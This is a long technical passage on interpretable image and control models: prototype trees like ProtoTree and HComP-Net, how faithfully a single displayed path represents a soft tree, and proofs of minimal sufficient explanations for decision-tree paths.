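A path through a ProtoTree records some prototypes as present in a photograph and others as absent. A prototype is present if at least one of the photograph's 49 latent patches lies within 0.69 of it, and absent if all 49 lie farther away. On one example path for a scarlet tanager, a red chest and a black wing are present and a black stripe near the eye is absent. The display can mark the regions of the new photograph that match the chest and the wing, but no region matches the stripe. It could mark the patch closest to the stripe prototype, but that patch would still be too far away to count as a match.

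An absent step is harder to check than a present one because the tree treats different causes of absence alike. The bird may have no stripe, it may have turned its head, or the stripe may be too blurred for the backbone to encode in the usual way. An absent step is also easier to overturn by accident, since one new object anywhere in the photograph could produce a matching patch, while overturning a present step requires removing every match.

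The explanation can't simply leave out the steps where the photograph doesn't match the prototype. In a full tree with nine levels, one leaf lies at the end of nine left-hand branches, so a photograph can reach it without matching any prototype. The explanation would then show nine pictures of things the bird does not have.

Nauta and colleagues consider it an advantage that a tree can use the absence of a prototype as evidence. This reduces the number of prototypes the model needs, and they consider it closer to how people reason, as in the game "Guess Who?", where a "no" also eliminates candidates. The comparison fairly describes how people narrow down a list, but a player who hears "no" knows what the question was. A ProtoTree's reader has to infer from a picture what is being tested, and then accept that the new photograph doesn't contain it.

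A step that finds its prototype in the image can also be uninformative. When a ProtoTree classified a white-breasted nuthatch, it found a dark tail, a contrasting eye, a patch of sky, a white chest and a blue-grey wing. Nauta and colleagues call the sky a learned bias. Another tree distinguished a gray catbird from a black tern by a green leaf, because terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water. Both displays reveal a reliance on the background that accuracy alone would not show.

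### Size and accuracy

In the standard comparison, from 2021, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy on CUB with about 202 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.2% with 2,000. However, the two models used different backbones, and the backbones had different pretraining (earlier training on other photographs).

| Model | Backbone and pretraining | Prototypes (CUB) | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
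| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34, ImageNet | 2,000 | 79.2% | 86.1% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50, iNaturalist for birds and ImageNet for cars | 202 | 82.2% | 86.6% |
| Three ProtoPNets | Three different networks, ImageNet | 6,000 | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| Five ProtoTrees | As for one ProtoTree | 1,008 | 87.2% | 91.5% |

iNaturalist is a collection of plant and animal photographs, so ProtoTree's bird backbone started with more relevant experience. On cars, where both backbones learned from ImageNet, the lead shrinks from 3 points to 0.5. ProtoPNet had an advantage of its own on birds, because its test photographs were cropped to the bird and ProtoTree's were not. These differences leave little basis for crediting the tree with the higher accuracy.

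The tree is smaller, but largely because of its shape. A binary tree with one leaf for each of the 200 bird species in CUB needs 199 internal nodes, and the pruned trees had about 202. A tree for the 196 car types needs 195, and the pruned trees averaged 195.4. Trees with only seven levels have 128 leaves, too few for 200 species, and reached just 41.8% accuracy on CUB.

A fairer test of the tree would compare it with a ProtoPNet of the same size. Peng and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with one prototype per class, which reached 72.6% accuracy on CUB and 87.7% on Stanford Cars. ProtoTree does much better on birds, where its pretrained backbone is better suited to the task, and slightly worse on cars. Sharing prototypes between classes may help with birds, since many species share features such as a white chest or a red throat, but these results can't separate that effect from the effect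 of pretraining.

The tree has a clearer advantage in how short a single explanation is. A path on CUB has 8.3 steps on average and never more than nine, whereas a ProtoPNet prediction depends on 2,000 scores. Combining five trees reduces this advantage, since the reader then has up to 45 steps to follow.

Having about one leaf per class can also cause errors, because all photographs of a species have to pass roughly the same tests, even if the birds don't look alike. A female scarlet tanager is yellowish, so it would probably fail the test for a red chest and end up at the leaf of another species.

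### Paths that follow a known classification

ProtoTree learns its own grouping of the classes, so its nodes have no names. Two other designs start from a hierarchy that people drew up. In *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019) arranged 15 ImageNet classes in a taxonomy with groups such as animals, vehicles and weapons. Their model, HPnet, gives every group its own set of prototypes, eight for each class or subgroup directly below it. At each level it works like a small ProtoPNet, and it multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of the final class.

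HPnet's explanation for a photograph of a capuchin monkey shows the evidence for an animal, then for a primate, then for a capuchin. In Wan and colleagues' trees, people guessed names like these after training. HPnet learns each node from examples labelled with those names, so the name correctly describes the choice at that node, but it does not describe what the prototypes respond to.

The prototypes at a node matter only for photographs that reach it. One ambulance prototype responds to lettering, and also to photographs of wine bottles and assault rifles. Hase and colleagues suggest that this may do no harm, because the model will usually have already ruled out "vehicle" for a wine bottle. A reader who saw that match without the rest of the path could easily misjudge its importance.

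A hierarchy also lets a classifier give a broad category without naming a specific class. Hase and colleagues give the example of a forklift, a class missing from the training data. HPnet classified it as a vehicle, mainly because of a wheel, and a separate detector then marked it as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. However, HPnet classified only 61% of forklifts as vehicles. On familiar classes, HPnet averaged 82.61% accuracy, and an ordinary network of the same type averaged 82.19%. But each HPnet started from the best of those ordinary networks, which had reached 84.93%, so adding prototypes lowered accuracy by about 2.3 points.

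*What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) replaces the everyday taxonomy with the evolutionary tree to find traits that related species share and other species lack. HPnet's training does not guarantee that its prototypes represent such traits. A prototype for a lion's mane and another for a bobcat's spots would together identify the cat family, although neither trait is common to the whole family.

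HComP-Net adds a loss that is high unless a prototype has a match in every species below its branch, and a second loss that penalizes matches in species on the other branches. Some groups share no visible trait, so the model also learns to mark prototypes that remain too specific. It leaves the marked prototypes out of the list of proposed traits but still uses them to classify. On birds, 16.5% of the prototypes were marked. Leaving them out makes sense for a biologist looking for shared traits, but it makes the list incomplete as an explanation of a prediction.

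One path in HComP-Net leads to the western grebe, a water bird. The first prototype highlights the neck, the second the area around the eye and the third the bill. People supplied the interpretations, such as that the first step concerns neck length. Every step is a positive match, because the model allows only non-negative weights. Manogaran and colleagues reject ProtoTree's use of absent features for their purpose, because a biologist cannot learn from a missing feature what related species have in common.

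Following a prescribed tree reduces accuracy. On 190 of the CUB species, HComP-Net reached 70.01% accuracy, compared with 36.18% for HPnet and 83.38% for PIP-Net, a prototype model without a hierarchy. Evolutionary branches do not always differ in ways that a small image patch can show. The hierarchy is more useful for species the model has not seen. When four species were held out of training, HComP-Net placed 53% to 97% of each species' photographs under the right ancestor, compared with 10% to 49% for HPnet.

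### A small tree for telling fish apart

In *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification*, Miao and Hung (2026) use a prototype tree to determine the sex of delta smelt, an endangered Californian fish, from photographs instead of invasive examinations. Ordinary networks had tended to focus on the bottom of the tank, so their system, FishProtoNet, first cuts the fish out of the photograph. One general-purpose model finds the fish from a text prompt, and another traces its outline. A ProtoTree with three levels then classifies the cut-out image.

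A tree of that depth has at most seven prototypes, and a path has at most three steps. The published sample path shows each prototype beside the training photograph it came from, labels it "present" or "absent", and ends at a leaf with a probability for each sex. The path is quick to read, but its prototypes have no obvious names. People struggle to see any difference between male and female smelt, so a reader can learn which part of the fish matched without learning what about it was male or female. *Deep Prototype Learning*, a 2026 survey of medical imaging, lists ProtoTree among models whose prototypes stand for image parts, and separates these from models whose prototypes contribute to the prediction but have no meaning that people can observe. FishProtoNet belongs to the first group by design, but it comes close to the second for a reader who can't name the difference between the sexes.

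Miao and Hung trained a separate tree for each life stage:

| Life stage | FishProtoNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spawning season | 54.76% | 49.21% | 51.50% |
| Early spawning season | 74.40% | 54.40% | 81.60% |
| Late or after spawning | 81.16% | 81.82% | 85.50% |

In the first row, 203 of the 346 photographs of the youngest fish show males, so always answering "male" would be right about 59% of the time. A path from that tree explains a prediction that is no better than this guess. In the last stage, the tree and the ordinary ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate, and the transformer scores about four points higher. The tree's final answer also draws on every leaf, not only the one at the end of the displayed path.

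### Fewer prototypes, or a fixed backbone

ProtoSolo, a recent model by Peng and colleagues, does not use a tree. It stores ten prototypes per class but counts only the best match in each class. In one example, a photograph of a Laysan albatross scores 4.99 against that species' best prototype and 1.92 against the western gull's. After weighting, the totals are 15.89 and 5.11. One prototype fully accounts for the albatross score, but the decision also depends on the other 199 species scoring lower.

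A prototype in ProtoSolo is a spatial pattern instead of an image part. ProtoPNet compares all the numbers in one cell of the backbone's grid, while ProtoSolo takes a single number from every cell and compares the resulting map of the whole image. The match therefore depends on where in the frame the pattern appears. The experiments used photographs cropped to the bird or car, which limits how much that position varies. ProtoSolo reached 89.5% on Stanford Cars but only 74.9% on CUB. Peng and colleagues skip projection here as well, which is better justified than for ProtoPNet because the average distance from a prototype to the nearest real map was only 0.01.

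A second line of work learns prototypes without changing the backbone. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree train the two together, and *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the result comes from good prototypes and how much from a backbone that adapted to them. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by freezing a trained backbone and learning a set of prototypes for it, called a codebook. Without using the class labels, it assigns each latent patch to the most similar prototype and moves each prototype closer to its assigned patches. It then learns non-negative weights that determine how much each prototype counts towards each class.

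ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy on CUB with a modern backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny, which scored 88.4% by itself. A single ProtoQuant model thus matches the five combined ProtoTrees of 2021, though much of the gain comes from the backbone. The method also works on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where it reached 77.86% with a ResNet-50 that scored 80.85% by itself.

Those accuracies depend on a large number of prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.76% to 67.21%. Further training after the cut raised it to 86.07%. A short list taken from the full model would therefore have left out much of what that model relied on, and the short list that gives high accuracy describes the retrained model instead.

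## Choosing which path to show, and how well it agrees with the whole tree

A soft tree's prediction is an average over all its leaves, so a display of one path omits part of the calculation. How much it omits depends on the rule that picks the path and on how the tree spreads its inputs across the leaves. The usual measure is agreement, the share of inputs for which the single path gives the same class as the full soft tree.

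### Three ways to get a class from a soft tree

The full average uses every node and leaf in the tree. With nine levels of tests, that is 511 nodes and 512 leaves. *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest* (Li and Cheng, 2019) describes having to visit every leaf as a drawback of soft routing.

The maximum-probability path leads to the leaf with the largest path probability. Finding it can take as much computation as the full average, because the program has to rule out a larger probability at every other leaf. A good search can skip some branches, since the product of the branch weights only shrinks on the way down. After finding a leaf with a path probability of 0.38, the program can ignore any branch whose product is below 0.38.

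The greedy path takes the heavier branch at each node in turn. It needs only nine of the 511 nodes, one per level. In an image model this saves little time, because the backbone does most of the computation before the photograph reaches the root.

Frosst and Hinton take each prediction from the maximum-probability leaf, so the path they display always ends at the leaf that produced the prediction, but it doesn't show how probable the other leaves were. Nauta and colleagues train ProtoTree on the average over all leaves and propose both kinds of path as ways to simplify it after training, so a single path's prediction may differ from the whole tree's.

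### A tree that gives three different answers

Suppose a tree with three nodes classifies inputs as X, Y or Z. For one input, the root sends 0.4 of the probability left and 0.6 right. The left node then splits its share 0.95 to 0.05, and the right node splits its share 0.55 to 0.45.

| Path from the root | Path probability | Class probabilities at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | X 0.55, Z 0.45 |
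| left, right | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | Z 1 |
| right, left | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 | Y 0.55, Z 0.45 |
| right, right | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 | Z 1 |

The maximum-probability path is "left, left", and its leaf favors X. The greedy path is "right, left", and its leaf favors Y. The full average gives X a probability of 0.21, Y 0.18 and Z 0.61. Z comes second at both of the displayed leaves, but it is the only class with nonzero probability at all four.

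Another drawback of the maximum-probability path here is that it turns left at the root, although that branch has a probability of only 0.4. In a ProtoTree, the left branch means that the prototype is absent, so the display would mark a prototype as absent even though the photograph matched it closely enough to send 60% of the weight to "present". A greedy path can't contain a step like this. Nauta and colleagues use the greedy path in their published explanation of the white-breasted nuthatch.

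The greedy path and the maximum-probability path can differ only when no path carries more than half of the input. If a path does carry more than half, every branch on it must have a weight above 0.5, so it is the greedy path. No other leaf can receive as much, so it is also the maximum-probability path.

### ProtoTree's results on bird photographs

Nauta and colleagues tested both rules on CUB with nine-level ProtoTrees, after pruning and projection. The figures are averages over five training runs.

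| Rule | Accuracy | Agreement with the full tree | Mean path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full average | 82.20% | – | – |
| Maximum-probability path | 82.19% | 0.999 | 8.3 |
| Greedy path | 82.07% | 0.987 | 8.3 |

The maximum-probability path gave a different species from the full tree for about one photograph in 1,000, and the greedy path did so for about 13. The greedy path's accuracy was only 0.13 percentage points lower than the full tree's, a net loss of about one correct answer per 1,000 photographs. Most of its other changes must have replaced one wrong species with another, or corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the changes. Nauta and colleagues found similar results for other tree heights and datasets, and concluded that one path can safely explain a ProtoTree's prediction.

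The figures support this conclusion for the class that the tree predicts. They are weaker evidence of how much of the calculation the path covers, because a pruned ProtoTree has roughly one leaf per species. In the small example, Z won by collecting probability from several leaves, which a species with only one leaf can't do.

If each species in a tree had exactly one leaf, and that leaf gave it a probability of 1, the species' probability in the full average would equal the path probability of its leaf. The maximum-probability path would then agree with the full tree on every photograph, even if the most probable leaf had a path probability of only 2%. The trees of Wan and colleagues have one leaf per class, so this agreement is automatic. ProtoTree comes close to this arrangement, so an agreement of 0.999 is weak evidence that its routing is decisive.

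The greedy path's agreement of 0.987 is better evidence. If the tree divided most photographs thinly among many leaves, taking the heavier branch at each node would often lead to a different leaf from the winning one. But this figure doesn't give the share of a given photograph that follows the displayed path either. A display could easily add that share, the path probability, because the program can compute it while following the path.

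In a tree with few classes and many leaves, the gap can be much larger. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* trained a soft tree with 64 leaves to sort artificial data points into four classes, so several leaves had to share a class. The full average reached 90.35% accuracy on the test points, while taking the heavier branch at each node and the most likely class at the leaf reached 83.10%. The two methods must therefore have disagreed on at least 145 of the 2,000 test points. The paper does not report how often they agreed, so the number of disagreements could be higher.

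### Showing more than one path

A display could include several of the most probable paths and their combined probability. In the small example, the top two paths cover 0.71 of the input and together give Z 0.32, X 0.21 and Y 0.18. This is enough to rank the right class first, although the missing 0.29 could still have reversed the order. Three paths cover 0.98, and the remaining 0.02 is too little to change the result. However, showing more paths makes the explanation longer, and the reader has to combine them instead of following one.

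Another option is to show one path with a measure of how uncertain the choice was. Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, used soft trees to model when doctors order brain scans for patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease. They take the decision from the maximum-probability leaf but calculate confidence from all the leaves. They also measure how widely the tree spreads a case, using the entropy of the path probabilities:

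−Σ P log P

Here P is the path probability of a leaf, and the sum runs over all leaves. The result is zero if one path has all the probability. In the small example it is 1.17, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four leaves, which is a reason not to rely on the displayed path. Pace and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty about the path from uncertainty within a leaf. A case may clearly follow one path and still end at a leaf that gives two actions similar probabilities. In their patient examples, both kinds of uncertainty were greater when the model predicted a scan than when it predicted none.

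Combining several trees makes the display longer, up to 45 steps for five ProtoTrees. The reader also has to weigh the paths against each other, because they may end at different species and the combined model averages the trees' class probabilities. Even if each displayed leaf usually agrees with its own full tree, the five leaves together may predict a different species from the five full trees.

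For images, some researchers show the single path as a picture instead of a list of tests. In *Rectified Decision Trees*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary hard trees on MNIST, using a neural network's predicted probabilities together with the true labels. The trees had more than 5,000 nodes and reached about 88% accuracy. Bai and colleagues point out that digits of the same class can follow many different paths, so listing the tests explains little. They mark in red every pixel that the path tests, and the marked pixels almost trace the outline of the digit. They take this as a sign of good interpretability, but acknowledge that they have no correct path to compare it with.

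Because the tree uses hard routing, the red pixels are the ones it tested. Their resemblance to a digit makes the explanation more plausible, but the picture omits the thresholds and the order of the tests, so a reader can't tell whether a test required a given pixel to be light or dark.

Li and Cheng studied a harder case, the deep neural decision forest, in which a deep network computes each node's score. They traced an image's route through the forest and computed a saliency map for each decision along it. *SegNBDT* (2020), which proposes a competing method for labelling every pixel of an image, criticizes these maps as noisy and having no meaning that people can perceive.

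### Hardening the tree during training

In a hard tree, the path is the full calculation. The simplest way to convert a soft tree to a hard one is to replace the sigmoid at each node with a yes-or-no test that uses the same weights and bias. The resulting tree follows the soft tree's greedy path, so the conversion loses little only if that path already agreed with the soft tree.

Sharpening the sigmoid after training doesn't help, because it doesn't change which branch is heavier. It only moves the full average towards the greedy path's answers, including the wrong ones. The sharpening has to happen during training, while the nodes and leaves can still adapt to it. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* tested this on its artificial data by varying the temperature, which is the inverse of the constant β in Frosst and Hinton's tree. A lower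 temperature makes the decisions sharper.

| Temperature during training | Soft tree | Same tree made hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| 1 throughout | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| 0.01 throughout | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

A constant low temperature narrowed the gap but gave poor accuracy, since nearly hard nodes are difficult to train. Starting at 1 and gradually lowering the temperature gave the best result both before and after conversion, and the two differed by a single test point. Starting at 100 put every branch weight close to 0.5, and the tree never fully recovered.

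### Keeping one feature per node

A hard tree can still be difficult to read if every node combines all the inputs. Marton shows the difference on CartPole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The program receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, numbered s₀ to s₃. In a tree that Marton trained with hard, single-feature tests, the root asks whether s₃ is at most −0.800. In a soft tree for the same task, the root computes

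σ(−1.14s₀ − 0.30s₁ + 0.94s₂ + 0.11s₃ + 0.99)

Keeping only this node's most heavily weighted input, the cart's position s₀, reduces its test to whether s₀ is below about 0.87. This discards the pole's angle, whose weight is almost as large.

The simplified test can also choose a different branch from the full test. For example, if the position is 0.8, the cart's velocity is 1 and both pole readings are 0, the full score is −0.22 and the simplified score is +0.08. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to an input's importance when the inputs have different units, because an input with a small weight may vary much more.

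Marton measured what conversion into ordinary single-feature trees cost in practice. The scores below are averages over 25 trials, and higher is better.

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree converted | Tree trained as hard from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 128 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −4 | −10 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −310 | −1,343 | −323 |

The converted tree scored lower on all five control tasks. On CartPole, its score fell from the maximum of 500 to about a quarter of that. The tree trained with hard tests also scored 500, so CartPole doesn't require soft routing, and the conversion itself caused the loss. Marton's results don't show how much of the loss came from hard routing and how much from discarding inputs. The loss also varied between tasks. On one small grid-world task, the score fell only from 0.954 to 0.932, while on another it fell from 0.839 to 0.262.

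*Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* uses the same simplification in a home heating system. A neural network first learned to control a heat pump, and trees then learned to imitate it. The trees choose among five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature.

The method is new in how it grows the tree. The program repeatedly extends the leaf whose output differs most from the neural network's and leaves the nodes above it unchanged, rather than training a full tree at once. Each new node learns only from the cases that the existing tests send to it. Training the lower nodes on firmly divided cases should reduce the error from hard routing, but it does not protect the discarded inputs.

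The paper compared trees of 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes over 14 test days. Given enough nodes, the selectively grown trees came closer to the neural network's daily reward than full trees of the same size. The paper does not report separate scores for the trees before and after simplification, so it is unclear how much performance that step loses. If the simplified tree runs the heat pump, a good final score would still matter more to a homeowner than a small conversion loss.

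### Training nodes to rely on few features

Another approach encourages each node to concentrate on a few inputs during training, so that later simplification discards less. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, keeps the tree's soft routing and adds a penalty that is largest when a node weights all its inputs equally and zero when one input has all the weight.

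Yang measures the result with an effective number of features, calculated from each input's share ρ of the node's total absolute weight:

N = 1 / (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_d²)

If a node with *d* inputs weights them equally, N equals *d*. The soft CartPole root above splits its weight 46%, 12%, 38% and 4% across its four inputs, so it has about 2.7 effective features.

Yang compared the new penalty with two common ones that shrink the weights, L1 (based on their absolute values) and L2 (based on their squares). The Wine dataset describes 178 wines by 13 measurements, and Digits contains 1,797 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The table gives averages over five runs.

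| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Yang's penalty | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The new penalty concentrated the nodes on far fewer features than L1 or L2 did. On Wine, accuracy fell by 6.1 points, or about two wines in a test set of 36. On Digits, accuracy was higher than in the tree with no penalty, but concentration doesn't seem to be the reason, since L2 raised accuracy more while hardly changing the number of effective features.

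For Digits, nodes also differ widely around the average of nine effective features. The most heavily weighted pixel held about 70% of a node's weight on average, and a node with exactly that share would have at most about two effective features. Some nodes must therefore still spread their weight over many pixels, and a path that passes through one of them is not much easier to read than before.

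Yang also trained trees to play CartPole and a small version of Pac-Man. In the runs shown in detail, the penalty reduced the effective number of features from 2.94 to 1.62 on CartPole and from 9.46 to 1.96 on Pac-Man, and the trees still succeeded in every test. Yang calls this evidence preliminary because it comes from only two runs per game.

Yang's tree predicts with all of its weights, so it avoids a conversion loss. But it is still a soft tree, so anyone displaying it has to choose a path and omit the others. Treating a node with 1.6 effective features as a one-feature test also simplifies it, and Yang leaves the accuracy of such simplified tests to future work.

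### A bridge policy with one node

The most successful conversion among these control systems is in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*. The task is to decide each year whether to do nothing to a bridge's steel girders or to maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace them. The inputs are the shares of the girders in four condition states, from best to worst. The soft tree has 1,023 nodes and was trained in a simulation, with a gradually decreasing temperature and an L1 penalty to push unneeded weights towards zero.

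After hardening the tree, the program simplified it in three ways. It removed nodes whose weights were so small that they always chose the same branch, then paths whose conditions contradict each other, and finally nodes whose two leaves recommend the same action. Only one node was left:

repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0, otherwise maintain

Here s₁ is the share of the girders in the best condition and s₂ is the share in the second-best. Over 1,000 simulated cases, the average long-term cost was 1,577 units per girder element for the soft tree and 1,594 for this rule. This difference of about 1% could be due to chance, because costs varied by about 700 units from case to case. In another 1,000 cases, the rule's average cost was 1,591 units, compared with 1,759 and 2,133 for policies from two conventional methods.

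The rule succeeded partly because two actions were nearly sufficient for this task. It never recommends rehabilitation, even for badly corroded girders. When the researchers added a requirement to rehabilitate whenever more than 10% of the girders are in the worst condition, the average cost fell to 1,561 units. The rule was easy to amend because it was readable, but the improvement also shows that the tree had left out something useful.

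Even this single node is easy to misread. It selects repair unless roughly 70% of the girders are in the best condition. Because the shares can't add up to more than one, the share in the second-best condition moves that threshold only between about 68% and 71%. The paper suggests instead that maintenance may be enough if the best condition is more common than the second-best. But if 60% of the girders are in the best condition and 40% in the second-best, the score is −0.71 and the node selects repair.

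### What agreement cannot measure

Agreement compares only the final classes, so it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the tests that led to them. ProtoTree's agreement would still be 0.999 if the display replaced every prototype's picture with a grey square, because the tree routes photographs by comparing feature vectors and never uses the pictures.

Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the root are sometimes less clear and less meaningful than those near the leaves. They suspect the tree's binary structure is responsible. The root has to divide all 200 bird species into two groups using one patch from one photograph, and there may be no recognizable body part that does this well. A node near the leaves may only have to separate two similar species, for which a distinctive wing or throat is enough.

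Every path begins at the root, so every explanation starts with the least clear tests, which also rule out the most species. Nauta and colleagues suggest trying trees with several prototypes and more than two branches at each node.

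## Proofs of what a path or a list of prototypes guarantees

Agreement is measured on test images, so even a score of 0.999 doesn't guarantee anything about an untested image. A proof covers every possible input, so it can establish that an explanation is sufficient. Researchers first developed such proofs for ordinary trees and have since extended them to prototype models.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

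A sufficient explanation can still contain conditions that make no difference, as "humidity is high" did on the overcast day in the tennis example. It is minimal if nobody can remove a condition without losing the guarantee. Suppose a model assigns an input to class *c*, and E is a set of conditions that the input meets. E is a minimal sufficient explanation if two statements hold:

- Every input that meets all the conditions in E receives class *c*.
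- If any conditions are missing from E, at least one input meets those that remain but receives a different class.

Logicians call such a set a prime implicant, so some papers use the name PI-explanation. Others call it an abductive explanation.

Izza and colleagues illustrate the definition with a function of four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

f = (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)

The function gives 1 if the first two inputs are both 1 or the last two are both 1. A tree trained on all 16 possible inputs has seven paths:

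| Path | Class |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | 0 |

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the path lists four conditions. Two of them, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1, are enough, because they give class 1 whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. Both are necessary, since (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) receive class 0. Removing any node would make the tree less accurate, so the two unneeded conditions don't mean it is badly built. The tree has to test some variable first, and for this input that variable doesn't affect the class.

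The gap grows with the number of features. If the function joins more pairs of inputs with "or" in the same way, the input (1, 0, 1, 0, …, 1, 0, 1, 1) follows a path that tests every feature, although the last two are enough to determine the output. With 20 features, the path has 20 conditions and the minimal explanation has two.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a better learning algorithm can't always avoid redundant conditions in a path. Their example is a function that gives 1 if at least one of its *m* inputs is 1. Whichever input the tree tests first, a value of 1 makes the output 1, and a value of 0 leaves the same function of the remaining inputs. Every correct tree therefore has a path on which the last input tested is 1 and all the others are 0. That path has *m* conditions, but the last one alone guarantees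 the output.

### Finding the unnecessary conditions

A program can check whether a set of conditions is sufficient by deleting the branches that the conditions rule out and looking at the leaves that remain, without trying every input. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that the conditions are sufficient exactly when all of those leaves give the predicted class.

To shorten a path, the program removes one condition, repeats the check, and puts the condition back if a leaf of another class has become reachable. It then moves on to the next condition. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) shows why this works. The tree has four paths to class 0, and the explanation has to block all of them:

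| Path to class 0 | Conditions that block it |
|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₄ = 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁ = 1 or x₄ = 1 |
| x₁ = 0, x₃ = 0 | x₁ = 1 or x₃ = 1 |

Only x₄ = 1 blocks the first path and only x₃ = 1 blocks the second, so we must keep both. Together they also block the other two paths, so we can drop x₁ and x₂. The same table shows that changing either x₃ or x₄ alone would have changed the class.

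Removing unnecessary conditions takes polynomial time, growing at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, one learning tool took an average of 70 seconds to train a tree, and removing the unnecessary conditions from the tree's paths took an average of 0.06 seconds.

A minimal explanation isn't always the shortest one. *ExplAIner* (2026) constructs trees in which one input has exactly two minimal explanations, one with *n* conditions and the other with *p*. If *n* is 3 and *p* is 50, a program that removes conditions one at a time in an unlucky order stops at 50, because none of those 50 can be removed on its own. Finding the shortest explanation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every tree.

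A minimal explanation can use features that the path never tests. In another small example from Izza and colleagues, the path for the input (1, 1, 1, 1) tests only x₁ and x₃, but the values of x₂, x₃ and x₄ also guarantee the class. Their 2022 paper considers only conditions on the path, since conditions off the path do little to explain why inputs on it receive their class.

### How common they are in learned trees

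Izza and colleagues examined trees learned from public datasets and published figures for 30 of them. They learned some trees with Interpretable AI, a commercial product designed to produce readable trees, and limited these to six levels. They learned the others with ITI, an older tool whose trees sometimes had dozens of levels.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
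| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

With Interpretable AI, the share of paths with at least one unnecessary condition was zero on three datasets and 86% on a dataset about cars. The second row of the table counts every possible combination of feature values equally, including ones that may never occur, so the share of real cases could be higher or lower.

In the shallow trees, an average of 17% to 45% of the conditions on affected paths were unnecessary, depending on the dataset, or only about one to three conditions on a path of six. Paths in deep trees can be much longer than necessary. On a thyroid dataset, Izza and colleagues found a path of 40 steps for which five or six features were enough. Some of that reduction may come from merging repeated tests of the same feature, which are common in ITI's trees.

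Trees optimized to be as small as possible have the same problem. In four such trees from earlier papers, between 55% and 75% of the paths had unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and every one has at least one such path.

### The case for keeping the full path

A defender of decision trees can accept all these results and still argue that the path faithfully records the computation. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the program tested x₁ and x₂ before it reached x₃. The proofs show only that the path is longer than a guarantee requires. Izza and colleagues make their conclusion depend on equating interpretability with short explanations, so a reader who doesn't share that standard can still think highly of trees.

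The reply is correct, and for some purposes the full path is the better explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether a program checked an applicant's age needs to see that test even if its result made no difference. A doctor, however, needs an explanation without unnecessary conditions, which Izza and colleagues point out may distract from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis.

However, the order of the tests is often an accident of training. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree as a classifier combined with one way of evaluating it. A tree that computes "x₁ and x₂" can test either variable first and give the same answers. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the path has one condition if the tree tests x₂ first and two if it tests x₁ first.

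They measured how often this happens by listing all the nearly optimal trees for a dataset. On COMPAS, which records whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, they found 3,913 such trees on average after excluding those with trivial redundancies. These trees contained only 2,135 different classifiers. Choosing a different equivalent tree changes the path a reader sees but not anyone's prediction.

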